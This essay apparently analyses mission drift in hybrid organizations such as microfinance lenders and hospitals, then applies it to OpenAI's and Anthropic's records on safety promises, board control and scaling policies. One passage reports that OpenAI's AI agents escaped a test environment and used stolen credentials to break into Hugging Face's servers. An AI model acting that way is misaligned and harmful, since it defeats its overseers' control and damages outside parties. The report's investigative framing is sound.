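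*Organizing logic multiplicity in hybrid organizations* (Pinz, 2024) compared seven Peruvian and seven Bolivian nonprofit lenders and also found that a culture that reconciles the different aims helps keep such organizations stable. *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises* (Cornforth, 2014) likewise lists careful selection and socialization among the ways to integrate commercial and social goals. The alternative to integration is to put commercial and social activities in separate parts of the organization.

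The AI labs have had to hire much faster than most nonprofits. Nearly everyone at Anthropic joined after the founders had settled its purpose. Like BancoSol, the company needs people from different professions. Someone who joined to sell a product may feel differently about delaying it than someone who joined to study its dangers.

### Measurement and growth

Managers can measure a charity's revenue much more easily than the good it does. Weisbrod and a colleague studied hundreds of US hospitals and found that nonprofit hospitals facing more competition paid their chief executives more in bonuses and less in fixed salary. Hospitals typically tie these bonuses to financial results because those results are easy to measure. The multitask model predicts that other goals would then suffer, but Weisbrod said further research was needed to find out whether they did.

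The severity of mission drift depends partly on how an organization earns its money. *The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) distinguishes differentiated hybrids, which do their commercial and social work separately, from integrated hybrids, which do both through one activity. A museum that pays for free school visits with income from its gift shop is differentiated, while a microfinance lender is integrated because the same loan helps the client and earns interest.

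In a differentiated organization, the commercial side can take money and attention from the social side, but an outsider can see this by comparing the two sides' budgets. In an integrated one, higher sales may also do more good, so it is harder to notice when the company starts choosing customers for their profitability. Ebrahim and colleagues give boards the main responsibility for keeping the two aims in balance.

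A frontier lab has features of both differentiated and integrated organizations. If it sells a chatbot and spends the proceeds on safety research, it is differentiated. But Anthropic also argues that building frontier models is part of the safety work, which makes it integrated. By that argument, almost any spending on building models can count towards the mission.

Growth strengthens all of these pressures by bringing in new customers, investors and employees, and it can do so early. In RSM's *JMS award for paper on social enterprises mission drift*, a researcher who studied Fairphone, a Dutch company that set out to make phones more ethically, describes an "acute potential for mission drift" when a young venture has to sell something and show that it is growing. Fairphone coped by treating the phone as part of a campaign to change the industry, so that selling more phones served its purpose.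 Anthropic's "race to the top" is similar. In both cases, a sincere belief that growth serves the mission could also make it harder to notice when it no longer does.

### Did microfinance lenders leave the poor?

Microfinance is the best field for studying mission drift statistically because it has many lenders that share a purpose and publish comparable figures. The usual measure is average loan size. Poor people generally borrow less, so a rising average may mean that a lender is moving to richer clients. The industry has worried about this since PRODEM's lending operation became BancoSol in 1992, and the debate intensified when Banco Compartamos, a Mexican lender, sold shares to the public and a handful of people made $450 million.

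Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance mission drift?*, used rating agencies' data on 379 lenders in 74 countries from 1998 to 2008 and found no evidence of mission drift in the industry as a whole. The average loan was smaller in 2007 than in 1999, although average income per person in developing countries nearly doubled over the study period. Older lenders did not make larger loans than younger ones. Group lending, which tends to reach poorer people, and rural lending both became more common. The preference for lending to women became somewhat weaker, the only measure that moved toward drift.

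Mersland and Strøm then looked at what makes loans larger. Lenders that earned more profit per client tended to make larger loans, as critics of commercial microfinance would expect. Lenders with higher costs per client also tended to make larger loans, and this effect was more than one and a half times as strong on a common scale. Processing a small loan costs nearly as much as processing a large one, so an inefficient lender struggles to serve poor people even if it has no interest in profit. Mersland and Strøm conclude that lenders were becoming more efficient, which offset the effect of profit on loan size.

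The study has some weaknesses. Large loans bring in more profit and cost more to manage, so it is hard to tell whether profit and cost affect loan size or the reverse. Mersland and Strøm tried to address this by using earlier values of profit and cost along with national economic data, but they admit that the national data helped little. The average could also have fallen because rating agencies reached the lenders with the smallest loans last. Most lenders appear in the data for only four to six years, a short time for detecting a gradual change.

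The study also did not follow lenders through a change from nonprofit to for-profit, which is the closest parallel to OpenAI's conversion. Mersland and other colleagues later studied 66 lenders that made this change between 1993 and 2011, comparing each new bank's results with an estimate of how it would have done as a nonprofit. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, interest rates fell by 3.9 percentage points and operating costs fell, but average loan size rose sharply. In Nepal, Sherpa (2025) compared lenders that had become profit-oriented with similar ones that had not, and interviewed people in the industry. Profitability fell at first and later rose. The number of clients and the size of loans both increased, which Sherpa takes as a sign of drift.

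Research summarized by Steele for the news service MicroCapital found that lenders generally lived up to their mission statements. It checked promises to reduce poverty against loan size, number of clients and use of group lending, and promises to help women or rural areas against the share of female or rural clients.

These results are less contradictory than they look, because an industry can keep lending to the poor overall while the minority of lenders that convert move towards larger loans. The converted lenders may not have drifted at all, since loan size is an imperfect measure of whom a lender serves.

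Armendáriz and Szafarz (2011), in *On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions*, explain why a lender's average loan size can rise without mission drift. Existing clients may have repaid small loans and now qualify for bigger ones (progressive lending), or the lender may take on richer clients and use the profit to reach more poor ones (cross-subsidization). They count the rise as drift only if the lender turns to richer clients for neither of these reasons and crowds out poor ones.

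Suppose a lender starts with 1,000 poor clients who borrow $100 each, and richer clients would borrow $1,000 each. In all three cases below, its average loan rises to $250.

| What happens | Poor clients | Richer clients | Average loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing clients qualify for bigger loans | 1,000 | 0 | $250 |
| Richer clients pay for more poor clients | 1,500 | 300 | $250 |
| Richer clients crowd out poor ones | 750 | 150 | $250 |

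Loan size alone cannot show whether a microfinance lender has drifted from its mission, because loans can grow for other reasons. Armendáriz and Szafarz add that a lender in a region with few very poor people may appear to have drifted when it has run out of such clients.

Capping loan size, rather than just measuring it, can itself cause mission drift. *The Regulation of Prosocial Lending* (2020) studied a French microcredit provider that had to keep its loans below a ceiling once it became a regulated institution. The ceiling led to drift away from the most vulnerable borrowers, whom such rules normally aim to help. Someone writing a scaling policy could make the same mistake by limiting whatever is easiest to count.

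### Hospitals that became for-profit

Hospitals offer a better test in one respect, because researchers can directly measure what happens to patients. HealthDay's *Hospital Conversion to For-Profit Status Ups Financial Margins* (2014) describes a study by Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha of 237 US hospitals that became for-profit. They compared changes at these hospitals with changes over the same period at 631 similar hospitals that did not convert, to cancel out trends affecting every hospital.

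Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the hospitals that converted to for-profit status and by 0.4 points at the others. Quality of care, measured by how often staff gave recommended treatments, improved by about the same amount in both groups. Death rates among patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, hardly changed in either group. The share of poor or minority patients did not fall. In Harvard Gazette's *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014), Jha called the focus on for-profit or nonprofit status "a distraction" for anyone trying to improve hospital care.

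This is a clear null result from a well-designed study, and it counts against the idea that an organization will abandon its purpose once it has owners. But conversions in the 1990s seem to have gone worse. According to The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?*, the older data generally linked them to higher death rates as well as higher margins. One possible reason is that by the mid-2000s Medicare was publishing quality scores for individual hospitals, so a hospital that let its care get worse was more likely to be caught.

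Another possibility is that nonprofit hospitals already behaved much like for-profit ones before they converted. Weisbrod found that they gave only slightly more free care. But of the 80 services he examined, nonprofit and government hospitals were significantly more likely than for-profit ones to provide 19 important ones, including emergency and hospice care. A hospital that closed an unprofitable department after converting could still score well on Joynt and colleagues' measures, which cover only the patients it continued to treat.

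### Telling drift from a justified change of strategy

Grimes and colleagues define mission drift as a gap that outsiders perceive between what an organization does and what they believe it stands for. A departure from past practice is not enough to show drift, because an organization that never changes may also fail its mission. Outsiders ask both whether the organization is still authentic and whether it is responding to a changing world, and they can answer yes to both.

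They predict that people will see a change as more authentic if leaders have clearly planned it, and as more responsive if it affects the core of the business. Google moved into robotics and health, far from its stated mission of organizing the world's information, but observers took this as a deliberate extension. Blockbuster, a video rental chain, was slow to change its core business when customers began renting films online, and people saw it as failing to respond.

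This research is useful for predicting criticism but less useful for deciding whether the criticism is right. A company can carefully plan a betrayal of its mission and announce it well. It can also rewrite the mission, as Facebook did after criticism of how it handled users' data, and then compare its conduct with the new version. Judging a change fairly requires going back to the original purpose and asking whether the change serves the people the organization set out to help.

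We can adapt Armendáriz and Szafarz's distinctions to AI labs. Progressive lending is like relaxing a safeguard because experience has shown that models don't need it. A lab that does this should be able to produce evidence that predates the commercial need. Cross-subsidization is like selling a product to pay for safety research. Safety research should then grow with sales, just as the number of poor clients grows at a lender that is actually subsidizing them. If a lab can show neither the earlier evidence nor the growth in safety research, drift becomes the more likely explanation.

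It also helps to look at many decisions together. A lab that is learning from evidence should sometimes find it needs stricter and more expensive safeguards than it planned. If nearly all of its changes make it easier to launch products, I would suspect drift, even if each change came with a reasonable explanation. That pattern would not prove drift, because the early rules may have been too strict, but it is harder to explain away than any single decision.

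### What carries over to AI labs

The findings about hiring probably apply best to AI labs, because they depend on how people with different training work together rather than on what the organization produces. The reassuring results from microfinance and hospitals are harder to apply.

One reason is that frontier AI requires so much money. In Mersland and Strøm's study, high costs pushed lenders away from the poor more strongly than profit did, and lenders avoided drift by lowering their operating costs. AI labs can also become more efficient, and the cost of reaching a given level of capability does fall. But a lab that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep building more expensive models, so it still needs investors. It also can't shrink to a size that donations would support and stay at the frontier, whereas the YMCA could close its upscale gyms and still run the others.

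These findings are also hard to apply to AI labs because nobody has an agreed measure of how safe a model is. Loan size is a crude measure of poverty, but it let researchers test the accusation of mission drift across hundreds of lenders and find it exaggerated. Joynt and colleagues could count deaths at hospitals that had converted to for-profit status. Since AI labs have no similar measure, one could drift for years without anyone being able to prove it, and a lab that had not drifted would find that just as hard to prove. Hospitals may have kept up their quality after converting partly because others were checking it, which would make them a poor guide to labs that mostly check themselves.

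The possible harm also differs. If a few lenders drift, some poor people lose access to credit, but other lenders may lend to them instead, so average drift is a good way to judge that industry. With frontier AI, a single lab that neglected safety might cause great harm even if the typical lab had not drifted.

Labs could make drift easier to detect by publishing how much computing power and how many staff they devote to safety research each year. These figures would have the same weakness as loan size, because they measure what a lab spends rather than how safe its models are. A lab could also inflate them by relabelling ordinary product work as safety research. Outsiders could still use them to check whether safety research was growing along with sales.

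## OpenAI's record, from nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI has kept its stated mission almost unchanged since 2018, but it has dropped or weakened several of the rules it adopted to protect that mission. Its own documents show what it promised. Much of what outsiders know about its conduct comes from sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, which went to trial in 2026. Most of the witnesses had money or a reputation at stake. On some points, the best evidence is press reporting based on anonymous sources.

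### The promise to help a rival

In its 2015 announcement, OpenAI described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It encouraged its researchers to publish their work and offered to share any patents with the world. Three years later, OpenAI wrote in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", meaning it had to put humanity's interests ahead of its own. It expected to need a lot of money, and promised to minimize conflicts of interest among its employees and backers.

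The Charter's most unusual promise was to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to AGI. OpenAI gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of what would trigger this. Keeping the promise could have been very expensive. But OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, and it would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values and was close enough to AGI.

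OpenAI has never publicly invoked the promise, but whether it applies may soon become an urgent question. The open letter *Not for Private Gain* quotes Altman's prediction that AGI will "probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. If he is right, some project will probably be within two years of AGI by January 2027. The letter's signatories asked whether OpenAI considered any competitor aligned with its mission.

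Altman left the promise out of the principles he published in April 2026. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That goes a little too far, because the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. In its place, Altman wrote that he expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This could lead to a joint slowdown but doesn't commit OpenAI to anything specific. The omission suggests that OpenAI takes the promise less seriously than it did, although it has not yet broken it.

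### A hundredfold limit on profit

By 2019 OpenAI had decided that it needed billions of dollars for computing and staff. OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company in which investors and employees could own stakes. The nonprofit's board would control the company, and the nonprofit would receive all profit above a cap, which for the first investors was 100 times their investment.

As TechCrunch explained, someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If the stake earned $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the remaining $2 billion, but if it earned $500 million, the investor would keep all of it. The cap therefore made no difference unless an investment returned more than 100 times the original amount, which very few do.

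In 2023 OpenAI explained that the cap on investors' returns removed an incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. Investors who have reached the cap gain nothing more from a risky launch, but those far below it want growth as much as they would in any other company. The cap therefore did little to reduce everyday commercial pressure.

OpenAI negotiated later caps separately with each investor. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", apparently for new investments. The post cites press reports that the caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, though OpenAI had not acknowledged this increase. At that rate a cap would double in about four years, so a patient investor might never reach it.

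The 2019 structure had other protections. Only a minority of directors could own stakes, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements that the Charter came first, even if this cost them their whole stake.

OpenAI said in March 2019 that it would focus on research instead of commercial products, and hoped to put off deciding how to make money until it had created safe AGI. Four months later, Microsoft became its preferred partner for selling technology that fell short of AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that licensing would fund the mission and that OpenAI would not license anything that conflicted with it. OpenAI did not break a promise, but the need for money quickly changed its plans.

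### Five days in November 2023

The nonprofit's board had the power to dismiss the chief executive, and used it in November 2023. Of its six members, Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. The other three were independent and owned no shares in it: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher.

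On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the independent directors dismissed Altman with minutes' notice. They removed Brockman as chairman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. OpenAI (2023) said publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Microsoft, which had agreed to invest $10 billion that year, received little warning. Brockman and several senior researchers resigned the same day.

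On Saturday, investors pressed for Altman's return. The press reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and reinstate him but had then let a deadline pass.

On Sunday, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati and other executives wanted a new board. The directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming service Twitch.

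On Monday, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI team, and it was ready to hire their colleagues too. About 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned.

On November 21, the board agreed to rehire Altman. D'Angelo stayed on the board, but Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Bret Taylor, a former chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and the economist Lawrence Summers also joined. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes a description of Nadella as "instrumental" in Altman's return and the choice of the new board.

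During the crisis, the directors also met Anthropic to discuss a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever confirmed this in court and said he was "not excited" about the idea, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). This is probably the closest OpenAI has come to joining a safety-conscious rival. But the directors were looking for new leaders in an emergency, and there is no sign they thought Anthropic was about to build AGI.

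Employees had a financial reason to want Altman back. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale at risk. But many employees were also loyal to Altman, and the board had barely explained its decision. Toner later said that many feared retaliation if they didn't support him. Once most employees had threatened to leave, the rest had little reason to stay. Sutskever testified that he signed the letter to try to save the company from destruction. The signatures therefore don't show that 745 people put money before safety.

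Altman's dismissal and return show that the board's legal power was not enough. Employees had agreed that the Charter came before their shares, but they were still free to leave. If they had gone to Microsoft, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with almost no staff. Altman later said that the board's power to fire him had not quite worked "in practice" and called this "its own kind of governance failure", California Insider reports. The episode is good evidence that investors and employees could overrule the people responsible for the mission, whether or not those people had been right to dismiss Altman.

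### Why the board dismissed Altman

The directors who dismissed Altman have given similar reasons for their decision. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner testified about a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley said the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what he told them. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and at the board's request he compiled a 52-page document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Murati, who was not a director, testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman denied that he was dishonest.

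The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and the firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but no full report. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had stated its reasons accurately and had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

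These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes and had withheld information about the release of ChatGPT. Directors cannot oversee safety without reliable information about it, even if no particular product worries them.

Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming the allegation was true, and the jury never ruled on it.

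The board's reasons for dismissing Altman are therefore weak evidence of a conflict between safety and profit, since a chief executive can lose the directors' trust at any company. The later changes to the board are more relevant. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience in safety. But the new board strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy, opened an anonymous whistleblower hotline and set up a committee to look after the mission.

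### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to study how people could keep control of AI systems much more capable than themselves. It publicly promised to devote to this work 20 percent of the computing power it then had. It disbanded the team less than a year later. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had never kept the promise, and that its leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

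There was no agreed way to calculate the 20 percent. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in 2023 and planned to give the team 20 of them, spread evenly over four years. The team would get 5 units a year, which would be only 2.5 percent of OpenAI's capacity if that capacity doubled in the first year. OpenAI could also have planned to provide most of the computing power in the later years, but it closed the team before then.

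This is the clearest evidence in OpenAI's record that building AI took resources away from safety. Products and safety research needed the same chips, and the safety researchers lost out despite a public promise. The US Atomic Energy Commission similarly diverted money from safety research to its favoured reactor. Fortune's sources were anonymous and may have included people who left on bad terms, which is a reason for caution. ChatGPT's unexpected popularity and the industry-wide shortage of chips explain why OpenAI would break the promise, but they do little to excuse it, since the point of reserving computing power for safety is to protect it when there isn't enough for everyone.

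At the end of 2024, OpenAI also dissolved Campbell's team, which had studied how to prepare for AGI. She testified that its members could apply for other jobs at OpenAI, but that she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. Closing a team is weaker evidence than breaking a promise about computing power, because companies often reorganize and move work elsewhere.

In May 2024, the press reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. This explained why outsiders had heard so little from former employees. Altman said he had not known about the provision on shares, and OpenAI dropped it after the reports. The agreements are strong evidence of a conflict because they gave the people who knew most about OpenAI's safety work a financial reason to keep quiet.

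### The restructuring

In late 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would run the business without the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would own shares in the corporation and fund charitable work such as health care and education. OpenAI justified the change by saying that its competitors could offer investors and recruits ordinary shares. Some of its investors had also negotiated the right to take their money back, with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its structure.

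In April 2025, *Not for Private Gain* asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. Its signatories included ten former OpenAI employees, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. They pointed out that Altman had told Congress in May 2023 that OpenAI's unusual structure kept it focused on its mission, and that he had listed nonprofit control and the profit cap among its safeguards. They asked what had changed by September 2024.

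The signatories also objected that OpenAI had not explained why simplifying the investors' shares required ending the nonprofit's control. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes.

In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The company completed the conversion in October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the new corporation and still appoints its board. Microsoft received 27 percent. The conversion also removed the cap on investors' returns.

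Outside enforcement partly succeeded. OpenAI gave up a plan it had publicly defended, and the attorneys general probably had more to do with this than the letter, because they could go to court. But OpenAI clearly gave in to investors' demands when it removed the cap, and losing that safeguard restored the incentive it had called dangerous in 2023.

It is less clear whether the nonprofit got a bad deal financially. Its share is now worth something even if OpenAI is only moderately successful, but the nonprofit no longer gets everything above the cap if OpenAI earns an enormous fortune. Schizer testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value, both in this restructuring and in Microsoft's 2023 investment, without properly assessing what it received in return. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion.

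Critics have also emphasized a change in the nonprofit's mission statement. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, noticed that the 2024 version no longer mentions safety. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, linked the removal of "safely" to the restructuring. This is weak evidence, because the new wording is nearly identical to the mission in the 2018 Charter, which OpenAI wrote before it had any investors.

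### Did OpenAI need the money?

OpenAI defends most of these changes by saying it could not have pursued its mission without the capital. *Not for Private Gain* quotes Altman as saying in 2023 that OpenAI had "tried and failed enough to raise the money as a nonprofit". This is convincing as an account of what it takes to build frontier AI, since donations had fallen far short of the cost.

But building AGI was only one way to pursue the mission. The Charter said OpenAI would "consider our mission fulfilled" if it helped others achieve the same result. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Campbell whether she understood how much computing power AI development required, she replied that it was needed for commercial products but "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". A smaller OpenAI could have studied other companies' models or advised governments. It would have had less influence over how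 companies build AI, so the defence depends on the argument that a safety-focused organization has to be at the frontier.

Even if OpenAI needed the capital, it may not have needed every concession it made. It told a court that its structure made it harder to attract investors and staff. But its valuation rose from $300 billion in April 2025 to $852 billion in May 2026 while the nonprofit kept control. Investors evidently accepted that control, at least in the form that survived. They might not have accepted the profit cap, so OpenAI has a better case for removing it.

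OpenAI's need for capital is least convincing as an excuse for breaking its computing promise. The company raised money largely to buy computing power, and having more computing power should have made it easier to keep a promise based on its 2023 supply.

### What the Musk trial decided

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, claiming that they had unjustly enriched themselves and betrayed a charitable trust, a legal duty to use his donations for the purpose he intended. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the conversion and order that up to $150 billion be paid to the nonprofit.

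On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony in Oakland, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, and he filed in August 2024. He argued that the breach was not complete until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the profit caps, or at least that he didn't know about it until then. (Altman told Congress that year that the caps were still in force.) OpenAI replied that Musk had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019. The judge had twice refused to decide herself whether Musk had sued in time, because the two sides disagreed about the facts. After the verdict, she said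 that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it, which will make an appeal harder, as Goldman reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

The jury did not decide whether Altman and Brockman's dealings with Musk had created a charitable trust, or whether the two men had violated it or unjustly enriched themselves. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, nevertheless called the verdict "substantive" and said the jurors had found that Musk's stories were "not facts". Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, replied that the jury had made no finding on the charitable trust, and planned to appeal. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) supports Molo on this point, since the jury stopped at the first question on its form. Molo also believes Musk would otherwise have won, but that is only a prediction.

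Although the verdict left the main dispute open, the trial produced useful evidence. Brockman revealed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, and Sutskever put his at about $7 billion. Stakes this large show how hard it had become to keep the Charter's promise to minimize conflicts of interest, but they don't prove that money influenced any particular decision.

The testimony also weakened Musk's claim that he was defending OpenAI's mission. Altman said Musk had wanted control of OpenAI and repeatedly tried to have Tesla absorb it. By the time he sued, Musk also owned a competitor, xAI. These motives give good reason to distrust Musk's account, but they don't affect whether OpenAI kept its promises to the public.

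### Three researchers dismissed in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August.

On October 1, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. A week later the researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. They addressed it to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

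Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and according to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believed that OpenAI had fired all three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

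OpenAI replied on October 9 that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details, as Chan reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Either account could be true. A lab has good reasons to protect some information even from evaluators it trusts, such as details that would help someone steal a model. A researcher can also break a reasonable rule for the sake of safety. OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting METR to investigate an embarrassing incident. Without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI punished them for misconduct or for being too open.

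The dismissals could discourage other employees in either case. The three researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and act in ways that used to be a normal part of working at OpenAI. Employees who are unsure what the rules allow will probably share less with evaluators than they could. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing its rules on what staff may tell outside evaluators. It could also let someone independent review the evidence against the three, because the company currently decides for itself whether a disclosure that might embarrass it was misconduct.

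## Anthropic's record on its promises about pace and pausing

Anthropic has made two promises about how fast it would build AI. Some early supporters remember a private assurance that it would not push the frontier of capability, and its first scaling policy required it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. The company now follows neither. It dropped the pause rule in February 2026, less than seven months before its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. In return, Anthropic tells outsiders far more about its risks than it used to.

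### The disputed assurance

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and reported that it beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on common benchmarks. This surprised some people who knew the company. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had invested in Anthropic, recalled Amodei telling him that the company was committed to not meaningfully advancing the frontier with a launch. The writer Gwern Branwen got much the same impression from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022. As Branwen understood it, Anthropic would build frontier models for safety research but sell only weaker ones until a competitor had released a frontier model.

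Neither Moskovitz nor Branwen produced a written promise, and both may have mistaken Amodei's description of current plans for a lasting commitment. Anthropic's published statements were weaker. In its 2023 essay on AI safety, Anthropic said that it generally did not publish its capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress, and that it had released Claude to the public only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This fits what the two men remember, but the essay contains no promise about later models.

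Amodei has since defended a different strategy. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed nine things Anthropic had done that seemed at odds with its mission, including its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled some of these things better, including this comment. But he insisted that a company sets a far more effective example from the frontier, and said this had been part of Anthropic's theory of change "for many years". Calvin had not raised the old assurance, but if Amodei's account is right, that assurance was either never the company's policy or not its policy for long.

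Whatever Amodei said in private, Anthropic no longer tries to stay behind the leading labs. Calvin's list includes $500 billion in computing deals and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei considers these ordinary business, and they are ordinary for a company that wants to lead. The assurance mattered because, in the race models, a lab that adds competition at the front gives its rivals a reason to cut corners. People who invested in Anthropic or joined it on that understanding have a reasonable complaint, but they can't enforce an unwritten promise.

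### The pause rule of 2023

Anthropic's first scaling policy took effect on September 19, 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) according to how dangerous they could be, and set safeguards for each level. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. If Anthropic became able to build more powerful models before it could meet the safeguards for them, the policy required it to pause training until it could. This requirement applied regardless of what competitors did, except in an extreme emergency.

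The rule had some effect. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and says the policy made it develop them faster. It also found that it could afford them, so it never had to choose between breaking the rule and accepting a very expensive delay.

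Anthropic did miss a smaller commitment, made in 2023, to write the ASL-4 rules before its models reached ASL-3. Later versions of the policy left this promise out, and in February 2026, nine months after activating ASL-3, the company still described its higher levels as "largely undefined". Specifying safeguards for models that don't exist yet is difficult, but by waiting so long Anthropic lost the main advantage of writing rules in advance.

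### Amendments in 2024 and 2025

After the policy's first year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced some of the tests the policy named for measuring how well a model works on its own. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, so they could have underestimated its abilities. In one area, the tests were not designed to provide the policy's safety margin, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale.

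Anthropic published these four failures rather than hiding them, and judged that none had created more than minimal risk. But in three of the four cases, its remedy included rewording the rule. In version 2.0 of the policy, released in October 2024, it extended the time between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. That version also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, so the pause rule already had an exception more than a year before Anthropic abandoned it.

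Version 2.1, in March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the threshold for automated AI research into a lower one, for models that could fully automate entry-level research work, and a higher one, for models that could dramatically accelerate progress.

Six weeks later, Anthropic relaxed its ASL-3 standard for protecting models from theft. The standard had always excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but made it the same month it first had to meet the standard. The company may have made the change because its engineers had learned what was feasible or because it was under pressure to launch, and outsiders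 had no way to tell which.

### What replaced the pause

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower threshold for automated AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the entire policy that set the threshold.

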